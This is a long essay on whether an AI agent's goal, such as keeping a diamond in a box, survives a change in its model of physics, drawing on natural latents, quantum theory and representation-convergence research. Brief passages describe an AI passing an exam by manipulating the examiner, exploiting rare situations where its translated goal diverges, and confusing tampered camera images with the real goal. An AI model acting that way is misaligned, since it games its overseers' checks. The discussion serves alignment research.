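An agent could apply the test without a prior list of objects or a division between system and environment, but it would need to know the small parts of its model and which operations on them count as elementary. A change in physics might alter both. Complexity may have an advantage here because, as Riedel notes, many different choices of elementary operations at very short distances become equivalent at larger scales. If that holds for the old and new physics, two agents with different microscopic models could roughly agree on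 which large-scale alternatives are hard to make interfere.

The agent can check whether each decomposition it tries is good, but several incompatible ones may pass. Suppose the diamond contains a well-shielded atomic nucleus whose spin was once entangled with a particle since lost in the heat of the room. One good decomposition then specifies whether the spin points up or down, and another whether it points left or right. Both can include the fact that the diamond is in the box, because that fact has many readable records, so the original goal has the same value in each. But no theorem guarantees that every good decomposition will include this fact. A goal about the spin would also depend on which decomposition the agent found first.

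## When is a variable in one model guaranteed to appear in another?

Wentworth and Lorell start from agents' models, whereas physicists look for everyday facts inside a quantum state. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about certain observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Their theorem gives the conditions under which Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's, whichever variables Bob uses. One use they propose is checking whether a scientific concept will carry over to a future theory. Applying the theorem to an agent's goal is an inference, in which Alice's model is the old one, where the programmers wrote the goal, and Bob's is the model that replaces it.

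### Mediation and redundancy

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observables, such as the images from two cameras on opposite sides of the open box. Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution $P(X_1,X_2)$ but may disagree about other things.

A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables if they are independent given its value:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda).$$

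The bias of a die mediates between rolls. An early roll is evidence about a later one only because it is evidence about the bias, so someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the later roll from the early one. The theorem assumes that each agent's latent variable mediates between the two observables, which means each model fully explains why they are correlated.

A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if either observable is enough to work it out:

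$$\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

The color of a bicycle, for instance, is roughly redundant over small patches of a photograph of it.

A natural latent is a variable that is redundant and also mediates. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed motions in two distant chunks are nearly independent given that temperature.

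### Why the translation must exist

The central result is that a mediating variable determines every redundant variable. Suppose that $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Fix a value $\lambda$, and let $q$ be the probability, given $\lambda$, that $f_1(X_1)$ equals a particular value $v$. Since $f_2(X_2)$ always equals $f_1(X_1)$, it also equals $v$ with probability $q$. Mediation makes the two independent given $\lambda$, so the probability that both equal $v$ is $q^2$. But because they are always equal, this probability is also $q$. Then $q^2=q$, so $q$ must be 0 or 1. $\Lambda'$ therefore has one definite value for each $\lambda$, which makes it a function of $\Lambda$.

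Bob's variable mediates, so if Alice's variable is a natural latent, and therefore redundant, it must be a function of Bob's. If both are natural latents, each is a function of the other, so they are the same variable with different labels.

No other variable has this guarantee. The first camera's image mediates between the two images, because once it is known, the second image adds no information about it. The same holds with the images swapped, so Bob may use either raw image as a latent variable. Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, so Alice's variable must be a function of each image alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

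A variable in a goal doesn't have to be a natural latent, because the proof uses only the redundancy of $\Lambda'$ and the mediation of the new model's variables. "The diamond is in the box" is not a natural latent over the two images, because they have much else in common, such as the brightness of the room and the exact position of the stone. But it is redundant as long as both cameras have a clear view, so any model that fully explains the correlation between the images must determine it. A redundant variable that also mediates is unique up to relabeling, because it contains everything the images share, but many variables are redundant without mediating.

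### Errors and coin flips

Few variables satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ be the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains for someone who sees only $X_1$ or only $X_2$, and let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}=I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ be the information that the observables still share given $\Lambda$. Then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\; I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+\epsilon_1\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{med}}+\epsilon_2+\epsilon_1.$$

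The first step holds because $X_1$ leaves at most $\epsilon_1$ bits of $\Lambda'$ unexplained. The second holds because any information $X_1$ gives about $\Lambda'$ is either shared with $X_2$ or among the $\epsilon_2$ bits that $X_2$ leaves unexplained.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it 1,000 more times. All biases are initially equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}=0$. The median of the first batch is uncertain by an average of 0.058 bits given the second batch. If we allow the same error for both batches, the median is uncertain by at most about 0.12 bits given the bias, compared with 1 bit if neither the bias nor any flips are known. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so the bound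 tightens to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits. Nearly all of it comes from coins that are almost fair.

The translation in this example works in only one direction. The bias nearly determines the median, but the median is compatible with a wide range of biases.

The error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so it is better to compare two groups of 500 die rolls than 1,000 separate rolls. Grouping also helps with the hundred photons that scatter off a carbon atom, each with an overlap of 0.9. The best measurement on one photon leaves about 0.86 bits of uncertainty about whether the atom is on the left or the right, while the best measurement on fifty photons leaves only about 0.0001 bits. "Left or right" is therefore very nearly a natural latent over two groups of fifty photons.

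### Natural latents and redundant records

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss quantum theory. In an online discussion of their paper, one reader asked why anyone needs natural latents if, according to quantum Darwinism, the surroundings already store redundant copies of every classical fact. The comparison below is an inference from the definitions used in natural latents and quantum Darwinism.

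| | Natural latents | Redundant records in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A joint distribution over observables | A quantum state |
| Reading the fact | Each of two observables is enough | Each of several fragments is enough; Riedel requires at least three |
| Remaining correlations | The variable must explain all of them | Redundancy alone sets no condition |
| Probability | Ordinary | Quantum, with incompatible measurements |
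| Division into parts | Both agents must accept the same one | Physicists supply fragments or regions of space |
| Guarantee | The other model determines the variable | Recorded facts are compatible with each other |

Some physicists do impose a condition like mediation. In its standard form, spectrum broadcast structure requires the fragments to be uncorrelated with each other given the state of the system. It also requires each fragment to identify that state. Together, these requirements make the state a natural latent over the fragments.

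Mediation is a useful check on copies that all come from one source. In Strasberg's example, the qubits are occasionally all wrong together. Someone who knew what had happened could still learn from one qubit whether the others were wrong, so the event does not quite mediate between them. The reading the qubits share does mediate exactly. Likewise, for a hundred screens connected to one camera, the exact natural latent is what the camera sent. The theorem would guarantee a translation of "the screens show a diamond" at least as firmly as of "the diamond is in the box".

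The difference in probability theory explains why physicists need a third record. The entangled atom and photon have a joint state with two equally good forms. If Alice and Bob read "left or right" from both particles, the results always agree and "left or right" is a natural latent. If they instead read "plus or minus" from both, "plus or minus" is a natural latent. The theorem holds for each pair of measurements, but no joint distribution covers both pairs, so Alice can't combine the two variables into a more detailed one. The choice of measurements, which is the main question for the physicists, is part of what the agents must already agree on.

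Part of the proof carries over to quantum states. If two regions are in a product state for each value of some classical label, then the results of measuring them are independent given the label, and the argument from $q^2=q$ works as before. Entangled regions have no such label, so a fully quantum theorem would need a different definition of mediation.

### When the conditions fail

An exact natural latent exists only if the observables become independent given the value of some quantity that each of them determines. Many pairs of observables have no such quantity. Suppose each camera correctly reports whether the diamond is in the box only 90 percent of the time, and that the errors are independent. Each image then leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is there, and the bound on the translation is 0.94 bits out of a possible 1, which guarantees almost nothing. Wentworth's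 missing person is a worse case, because nothing the agents observe shows whether that person is happy. A new model might still contain the variable, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The agents may also disagree on predictions, since a better theory usually predicts something differently. They need to agree only about the two chosen observables, and for a redundant variable they can disagree somewhat even about those, as long as a conflict between $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ is practically impossible under Bob's model too. Revising the estimate of how often burglars visit doesn't violate this condition, but a new model that allows for tampering with one camera does, because the two images may then give conflicting evidence about the diamond.

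The division into observables can by itself determine whether information is redundant. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) examines Wentworth's earlier definitions and gives the example of two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. If the variables are the two positions, the shared sign can be inferred from either one, so it is redundant. If the variables are instead the center of mass and the distance between the particles, nothing is redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on one division, so it doesn't answer this objection. *Quantum Mereology* attempts to answer the same kind of question for quantum theory by searching for a factorization.

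Chan and colleagues also object that information theory doesn't account for how a model encodes its information. A one-way function is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Its output may contain all the information in its input, yet nobody can recover the input in practice. Similarly, a new model might contain the information about whether the diamond is in the box, but in a form that nobody can extract in practice.

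In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) lists representation among the problems that natural latents leave open. Natural latents help identify the variables that should appear in high-level laws, but they give little information about the laws and don't show how to generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level description. Wentworth still considers them a major advance, arguably the only rigorous one so far, but writes that the main focus of the research shifted away from them in 2025.

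The guarantee may also fail for agents that optimize strongly, because the errors in the theorem are averages over the distribution that Alice and Bob share. If the goal and its translation differ in one situation in 10,000, the error is at most about 0.0015 bits. But an agent that chooses its situation may seek out these exceptions if the translated goal is easier to satisfy there. Its actions also change the distribution, so a bound calculated for the old distribution no longer applies. This is an inference from the definitions, not a result in Wentworth and Lorell's paper.

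### Do AI systems converge on the same variables?

Wentworth and Lorell believe that different minds usually end up with similar concepts. Part of their evidence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. For each of about a thousand captioned images, Huh's team found the image's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model. The two lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

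*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such tests by chance. Wide networks tend to look similar under some measures even when they are unrelated, and deep ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with those from randomly shuffled pairs. The trend toward overall similarity then largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are near each other remained, but agreement about distances did not.

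Even the agreement about neighbors may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbors in much larger collections, and the overlap fell from 13.5 percent with 1,024 items to 0.8 percent with 15 million. With enough images to choose from, a vision model matches a picture of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organize the details differently.

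*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) argues that networks converge on relations between items, not on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) attributes much of the dispute to some tests being stricter than others. An item's ten nearest neighbors lie much closer to it in a collection of millions than in a collection of a thousand, so the larger collection sets a stricter test. The overlap between networks stays roughly stable if the number of neighbors grows with the collection. The paper also shows that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend toward overall similarity, so it leaves open whether there is such a trend. The evidence is most favorable for coarse facts such as "in the box."

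None of these comparisons tests the theorem directly, because vision and language models do not predict the same observables. Li, Ma and colleagues come closer to a direct test in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026). They trained identical predictors on five simulated environments, such as a maze and a rope, but gave each a different fixed vision system. With transformer-based vision systems, the predictors' internal states mostly grew more alike during training. A predictor with an older convolutional network remained different. It also planned worse, succeeding at pushing an object into place 26 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the reference model, so it may not have learned the same predictions.

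*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that process molecules, materials and proteins. On familiar kinds of structure, the models that predicted energies more accurately also had more similar internal representations. On very unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models collapsed to representations that contained little information, and these were similar because they left out the same things. An agent that creates unusual situations would be relying on its model in such unfamiliar cases.

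Similarity between whole networks does not show that they contain the same individual variables. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a method that learns one dictionary of features for several language models. Labels that fit a feature in one model largely fit it in the others, and the features have related functions across models. This evidence does not establish that a shared feature has the same causal effect in every model.

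### Two models of an orbit

Planetary motion offers a cleaner test, because the right variables are known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force, but it did not extend them according to Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas found a different, nonsensical law of gravity in each of five samples of the transformer's predictions. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

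Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to giving the transformer its coordinates as thousands of unrelated symbols. They supplied ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With two positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost exactly ($R^2$ about 0.999) and the shape of the elliptical orbit less well (about 0.9). With a hundred, it encoded the shape of the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The version that relied on ellipses also made more accurate predictions.

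The theorem is compatible with this result. Without noise, any sufficiently long stretch of an orbit determines the ellipse, so the ellipse is redundant between an early stretch and a late one, and a model that fully explains the connection between them must determine it. The transformer with two positions has enough information to do so, because the strength of the sun's gravity is constant in the data, so two successive positions fix the orbit. But Liu and colleagues looked for variables that are weighted sums of the network's internal activity, and the guaranteed translation may give the ellipse as a more complicated function of that activity, which would be harder to read.

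### Pointing at the right variable

Programmers who wanted an agent to care about diamonds might supply labeled examples and hope that the agent extends them as intended, much as Vafa and colleagues did with forces. Whether it does is part of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, which is to find the functions of variables in another model, if any, that correspond to the latent variables people care about. The theorem shows that a corresponding function exists for some variables, but it doesn't identify the variable the programmers meant.

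One commenter on Wentworth's update draws the same distinction between an AI system that has human value concepts and one whose designers can point at those concepts. Another doubts that concepts such as love and humor are natural for a mind with a different structure. If they are not, designers might have nothing suitable to point at.

Natural latents could still make it easier to point to a variable by shortening the list of candidates. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. If each well-chosen example eliminates half the candidates, ten examples are enough to pick one variable from a thousand. But Chan and colleagues point out that the theory does not yet establish that the list is short. The theory describes all the redundant information in a system, and every function of that information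 is redundant too.

According to Wentworth, one can partly break this information up by looking for components that are natural over particular pieces of a system, such as the separate wires and transistors in a circuit. For the box, this would improve on decoherence, which treats the diamond and the diamond plus a piece of the lid alike. One can infer where the rest of the diamond is from any layer of it, but not where the lid is, because the lid moves separately. The position of half the diamond is also no longer a competing variable, since it contains the same information as the position of the whole as long as the diamond stays in one piece.

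*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure in different models does not settle what that structure represents. A shared variable could therefore represent "both cameras show a diamond" instead of "the diamond is in the box." These statements always have the same truth value as long as nobody tampers with the cameras, so no number of untampered images can distinguish them. A forged image labeled "no diamond" would distinguish them, but the programmers can supply that label only for forgeries they have detected.

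## Do everyday objects survive a change in the physics beneath them?

Physicists have revised their account of what a diamond is made of several times, from classical atoms to nuclei and electrons to quantum fields, without changing how jewelers work. If there is a general reason for this, new physics is less of a threat to an agent's goal about diamonds than the story of AIXI-atomic suggests. The best candidate is effective field theory, which explains why short-distance details hardly affect large objects.

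### Why small scales rarely matter

Carbon-14 gives a good example, because it is radioactive. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described decays like this one as the work of a force that acts at a single point. Physicists later found that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the force over a tiny distance. If a particle of mass $M$ carries a force of strength $g$, and $q$ measures the energy and momentum it transfers, the strength of the process is proportional to

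$$\frac{g^2}{M^2-q^2}=\frac{g^2}{M^2}\left(1+\frac{q^2}{M^2}+\cdots\right)$$

in units where the speed of light is 1. When $q$ is much smaller than $M$, only the first term matters, so Fermi could describe the whole effect of an unknown particle with one measured number, $g^2/M^2$. The W has a mass of about $8\times10^{10}$ electronvolts, while $q$ in the decay of carbon-14 is at most about 670,000. The second term is less than a ten-billionth of the first.

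An effective field theory does the same for everything above a chosen energy $\Lambda$, the cutoff. Its Lagrangian, the expression that determines the equations of motion, has the form

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\sum_i\frac{c_i}{\Lambda^{n_i}}\,\mathcal O_i .$$

The $\mathcal O_i$ are all the further interactions that the symmetries of the theory allow, and the $c_i$ are numbers that physicists measure by experiment. At energy $E$, each interaction contributes roughly $(E/\Lambda)^{n_i}$. Physicists can write down such a theory without knowing anything about what happens above the cutoff. As the *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) put it, "we do not need quantum gravity to describe a cup of tea."

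Steven Weinberg argued in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* that a future theory is unlikely to escape this pattern. If a quantum theory obeys special relativity at low energies and distant experiments do not influence each other, it will very likely look like a field theory at those energies, even if the final theory is something quite different, such as string theory.

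### Carroll's argument

Sean Carroll applies these ideas to daily life in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Quantum field theory is the right framework at everyday energies.
2. Each effective field theory specifies its own domain of energies and interaction strengths. Once physicists have tested it there, it will stay accurate there.
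3. The Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity, is an effective field theory.
4. Its tested domain includes every energy relevant to chemistry, biology and technology.
5. Any new particle or force strong enough to affect ordinary matter noticeably would already have shown up in experiments.
6. The laws underlying everyday life are therefore completely known.

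The fifth step relies on a symmetry of quantum field theory. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate to produce the unknown particle, at a related rate. Colliders would have made such particles in large numbers unless the particles interact very weakly or are very heavy, and in either case they hardly affect a diamond.

Carroll takes a cutoff of $10^{11}$ electronvolts and counts energies below $10^9$ electronvolts as everyday. A carbon-carbon bond has an energy of about 3.6 electronvolts, so for an interaction with $n_i=2$, the correction from physics above the cutoff is about $(3.6\times10^{-11})^2$, or roughly $10^{-21}$.

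This is a strong argument that no discovery will change how we expect diamonds to behave. It also implies that "the diamond is in the box" is a function of the state of the quantum fields, since two identical states cannot give different answers. But the argument doesn't give us that function. An agent could accept every step and still be unable to find the diamond in its model, because effective field theory explains why predictions about diamonds will still hold, but not how to translate "diamond" into the model's terms.

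Some philosophers would say that the goal needs no translation because it belongs to its own level. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) describes a view on which physics is an endless tower of effective theories, each with its own ontology and laws. An agent that kept a separate model for each level could leave its goal in the model where its programmers defined it. It would still have to connect the levels whenever its plans relied on the deeper one, such as a plan to build a machine that rearranges nuclei.

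### Objects as useful patterns

David Wallace, a philosopher who defends the many-worlds interpretation, judges whether a large object is real by what he calls Dennett's criterion, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a macroscopic object is a pattern, and the pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, above all for explaining and predicting. *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Blackshaw and Franklin, 2026) quotes Wallace's example that a tiger is any pattern that behaves as a tiger. A diamond would be any pattern that scratches glass, bends light strongly and stays where someone puts it.

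The criterion suits an agent whose physics may change because it does not specify what the pattern must be found in. In *The Classical Stance*, Mulder (2024) points out that Dennett could keep a pattern first found in atoms even if the atoms turned out to be excitations of a field.

Wallace also defines what it means for one theory to instantiate another. Theory A instantiates theory B over some domain if a fairly simple map from the histories of A to those of B takes every history in the domain that obeys A's laws to one that approximately obeys B's. The map must be simple because, with an arbitrarily complicated one, almost anything could count as containing a diamond.

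Mulder objects that the criterion assumes more than Wallace admits. Decoherence makes some ways of writing a quantum state special, but that does not make one set of patterns more real than another. Mulder compares this to the frame of reference in which the cosmic background radiation looks the same in every direction, which is physically distinctive but has no special status in relativity. Wallace counts distinctive patterns as real because they are useful, but usefulness seems to depend on who is describing the world and why. Dennett himself allows that two people with different aims may find different patterns in the same data.

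Wallace replies that some theories explain and predict better than others whoever uses them, so this is not just a matter of human convenience. One of Mulder's own examples illustrates this. The sum of $mv^2$ over the particles of a gas is closely related to its temperature, which appears in many successful laws. The sum of $m^2v^3$ is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it. Dennett adds that a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is more efficient than listing every detail, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

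The best reply is that any creature or machine that predicts things has to store information, and information stored in states that decohere quickly does not last. This pushes anything made of ordinary matter that describes the world toward the same classical patterns, whatever its interests. A computer that used quantum error correction to preserve its memory might be an exception. Mulder grants that the need for lasting memory may explain why we notice these patterns, but considers that an empirical question and denies that it makes the patterns more real.

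Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for specifying a goal, because the agent needs to know only which pattern the programmers meant, not whether the diamond is more real than rival patterns. Mulder's objection matters here in a different way. A great many patterns pass Dennett's test for efficient descriptions, including half the diamond, and human interest singles out the whole stone.

### From classical to quantum mechanics

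The first change of theory is the best understood. Let $x$ be the position of the diamond's center and $V$ its potential energy. Quantum theory implies that

$$m\frac{d^2\langle x\rangle}{dt^2}=-\langle V'(x)\rangle\approx-V'(\langle x\rangle),$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over the quantum state. The approximation holds if the state is narrow compared with the distance over which the force changes, and the average position then obeys Newton's law. A one-carat diamond easily meets this condition. If its center started out localized to within a nanometer and nothing disturbed it, the uncertainty would grow to only about a tenth of a millimeter in the age of the universe. "Take the average position" is the kind of simple map that Wallace's definition requires.

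The map fails if the state divides into branches. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether a thief takes the diamond, with weight 0.7 on the diamond staying in its box and 0.3 on its ending up ten meters away. Its average position is three meters from the box, where there is no diamond in either branch. The agent has to apply the map within each branch, so it needs a criterion for finding branches. Criteria based on decoherence, redundant records and computational difficulty all identify the right branches here. All three require the model to be divided into parts, and the assumption most likely to fail is that the agent knows how its new model divides.

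It also helps that the old model was incomplete. Classical physics cannot explain why atoms are stable, so the programmers' idea of a diamond always rested partly on how diamonds were observed to behave. A definition based on behavior still applies when a better theory explains that behavior.

### Branches, particles and collapses

Now let the agent keep the quantum formalism but change its interpretation, from Everett's many worlds to the theory of de Broglie and Bohm. In Bohm's theory the wavefunction $\psi$ evolves as before, but there are also particles with definite positions $Q_k$, which move according to

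$$\frac{dQ_k}{dt}=\frac{\hbar}{m_k}\,\mathrm{Im}\,\frac{\nabla_k\psi}{\psi}\bigg|_{Q_1,\dots,Q_N}.$$

The agent can apply its original classical function $g$ directly to these positions. If the positions follow the Born rule, as the theory normally assumes, the chance that the particles form a diamond in the box is 0.7. The branches with the diamond inside also have a total weight of 0.7, so the two theories give the same expected utility.

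All three physical criteria still apply, because the wavefunction is the same. Each particle's velocity can depend on the positions of distant particles, so the motion is not local. But the forces in the equation for the wavefunction are still local, and Blackshaw and Franklin say this locality is why decoherence favors definite positions.

The two theories do disagree about what counts as a diamond. In Bohm's theory, the particles occupy only one branch, but the wavefunction of the other still contains a pattern that behaves like a diamond. That pattern is a diamond by Dennett's criterion, but followers of Bohm say that matter consists of the particles and that the other branch contains none. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to many-worlds theories on similar grounds. He argues that a theory should account for the objects we see by positing localized things in ordinary space, and that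 a wavefunction alone does not supply them. Blackshaw and Franklin report the usual answer, that the basic stuff of quantum theory need not be localized as long as localized patterns emerge from it. An agent that switched between these theories would have to decide whether its goal was about patterns or about what they are made of.

Collapse theories change the physics. In the best-known version, which Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986, each proton or neutron suddenly becomes localized at random, on average about once every 300 million years. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{23}$ of them, so one becomes localized roughly every ten-millionth of a second, and each event localizes the whole stone. A superposition of "in the box" and "outside it" would end almost at once, even without light or air.

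Decoherence and redundant records still pick out the right alternatives under this theory. The complexity criterion loses part of its justification, because collapse leaves almost nothing of one branch to recombine with the other. For positions a centimeter apart, a single collapse multiplies the weight of the losing alternative by about $e^{-10^{10}}$, but the tail that remains has the same shape as before. This tail is negligible under a goal that multiplies by branch weight, but it counts in full under a goal that there be a diamond in the box somewhere in the quantum state.

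This step is also the first to break one of Carroll's premises, that ordinary quantum theory holds at everyday energies. Collapse theories predict slightly different experimental results, such as a very faint heating of matter. The everyday diamond survives because these differences are far too small to notice.

### From a lattice to relativistic fields

Riedel's theorem about records and Taylor and McCulloch's definition of branches both describe the world as a grid of separate sites. The Core Theory has no grid, and under it neighboring regions can't be completely separated. Even in empty space, the fields inside a box are entangled with those just outside it.

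Electromagnetism adds a further problem. The total charge inside a box can be calculated from the electric field at its surface, so the contents of the box and its surroundings cannot vary independently. Carroll (2021), in *Reality as a Vector in Hilbert Space*, notes that in such theories the space of states does not divide exactly into one factor for each region.

The resulting blur is small for matter. For electrons, the relevant length is about $4\times10^{-13}$ meters, roughly one four-hundredth of the distance between neighboring carbon atoms in a diamond. Correlations in the electromagnetic field reach further but still fade with distance. The agent can leave a thin gap between regions and ignore the remaining correlations. This makes "in the box" slightly vague at the edges, but the phrase was already vague for a stone balanced on the rim.

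Relativity makes fixed lengths harder to use. Riedel's rule requires records to be a certain distance apart, but observers in relative motion measure different distances. An observer moving along a row of records at 87 percent of the speed of light would measure it as half as long. The programmers could specify distances measured at rest relative to the box, but they would have to add this to the goal, because the new theory has no preferred frame.

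The grid spacing is a problem for the complexity criterion too. Halving the spacing gives eight times as many sites in the same volume, so the number of operations needed to swap two branches will generally rise. Effective field theory implies that measurement results hardly depend on the spacing, but this doesn't apply to the number of operations, which is not a measurement result. The diamond should still meet the criterion, since the gap between the two complexities is enormous, but a small object near the borderline might form separate branches on one grid and not on another.

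### When space itself is emergent

Some physicists think that space is not basic either. Carroll defends an extreme version of this view, the one that Stoica disputes, in which everything has to emerge from a quantum state and a list of possible energies. The first step is to divide the state into parts that each interact directly with only a few others. The more mutual information two parts have, the closer together they count as being. If these distances fit a smooth geometry, that geometry is space.

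Carroll calls the program ambitious and accepts that it may fail. The construction works best for nearly empty space with weak gravity, and nobody has shown that ordinary objects would move according to the distances it defines. Most of it assumes time rather than deriving it. The symmetry between moving observers is probably only approximate, because the space of states for any finite region appears to be finite-dimensional, and such a space cannot represent that symmetry exactly.

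The physical criteria for the diamond start from locality, a length scale and a division into parts. Here all three are outputs of an unfinished construction, so the criteria could all fail at once.

The same quantum theory can also be described in terms of different spaces. Some theories without gravity appear to be equivalent to theories with gravity in one more dimension. A box in the larger space need not be a region of the smaller one. An agent that had learned the description with fewer dimensions could predict everything correctly and still have a different notion of "nearby" from ours.

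*Spacetime emergence* (2024) objects to saying that space must reappear at low energies, as atoms do. When physicists say that a theory holds in a low-energy regime, they normally have in mind a field theory that covers all energies, which gives "low energy" its meaning. If the deeper theory is not a field theory, or has no space in it, something else has to explain what "low energy" means. Carroll's argument about everyday life therefore can't show how space would emerge, but it does give good reason to expect that any acceptable theory will match the Core Theory's predictions about diamonds.

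This leaves the agent's input as the only thing that stays fixed, because any new theory must still predict the camera images. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore still applies to an open box in clear view of two cameras, since it does not rely on space, only on an agreed division of the input into two images. But the theorem covers only facts that the input reveals, so it helps little with a box that nobody will ever open.

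### Would an AI keep human-scale concepts?

Writers on AI disagree about whether a capable system would use anything like our concepts. In his 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky to this question. Wentworth expects most human concepts to have a reasonably short translation into the AI's terms. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting the AI's concepts to be alien, at least where it matters, and gives that view a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically correct.

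In the discussion below the essay, a reader asks how a system that understands human concepts could fail to use them. The reply describes an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains humans and their ideas somewhere, in the sense that it simulates people in full detail, but the AI never reasons with those ideas. Anyone giving it a goal would have to state the goal in terms of quantum fields.

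The reader objects that such an AI could surely pass a physics exam, so it must be able to adopt our concepts when it needs them, much as physicists still use Newton's laws. The reply is that it could pass without our concepts, by simulating the examiner as a physical system and producing whatever marks on paper lead to a high grade. Another participant adds that this works only while there is a real person to simulate. When nobody is checking, as with a diamond in a sealed box, the AI has no human reaction to predict. "What a person would accept" then has to refer to something inside its model, which may be a stand-in that matched human judgments only during training.

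The quantum-field AI, taken literally, can't be built on an ordinary computer. Describing a general state of 300 two-state particles takes $2^{300}$ numbers, about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real system has to leave out nearly everything, and effective field theory explains which details it can leave out with little loss of accuracy. This makes alien concepts less likely in any agent with limited resources. The argument doesn't apply to the diamond maximizer as Arbital defines it, because that machine has unlimited computing power.

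*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* makes a related argument from chaos, using a gas made of tiny billiard balls. With each collision, the balls' paths come to depend on later digits of their starting positions. If every collision multiplied an error by ten, someone who knew the positions to sixteen decimal places would lose track of the balls after about sixteen collisions. Any observer with limited precision can still make predictions using quantities that the collisions do not change, such as the total energy.

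*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against expecting very different minds to converge on the same summaries. Physics offers some support for this, because deriving one theory from another usually involves choices. To count the possible states of a classical gas, physicists divide a continuous range of positions and speeds into cells, and nothing in classical mechanics fixes the size of the cells. To get Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's, they have to split the single geometry of spacetime into separate measures of time and space, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on which quantities they want to preserve. In optics, the ray theory of light predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that a lamp makes inside a coffee cup. The wave theory gives the correct finite pattern, but physicists still use rays to explain its shape. An observer with other interests could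 make some of these choices differently.

If the number of particles is fixed, changing the size of the cells adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of the gas, so entropy differences do not change. The choice of which quantities to track has larger effects. An observer who recorded only the total mass in the box could not tell a diamond from an equal mass of graphite.

The concepts a system learns also depend on the instruments that collect its data. Present AI systems learn mostly from photographs and text, which people made at a human scale and about things that interest people. That is enough to explain why many of these systems have a concept of a diamond. *The Concept of Representation in ML* questions whether the similarity between these systems' concepts is evidence that reality has a single structure. An agent that gathered its own data with very different sensors would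 be a better test of this.

Yudkowsky's comment on the essay is milder than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to differ most from ours when they depend on the thinker's own workings, as "easy to understand" does, and he includes human values among these. The position of a diamond is much more like the electron case, so even on his view an AI could well have a variable for it. He suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at such a variable.

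## How could an existing goal be rewritten for a quantum model?

Even if a quantum model contains a variable for the diamond's position, a utility function written for classical states cannot take a quantum state as its input. The programmers or the agent must rewrite the function. The most direct approach is to translate each state of the quantum model into a state of the old classical model, which the original function can evaluate.

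### Matching the states of two models

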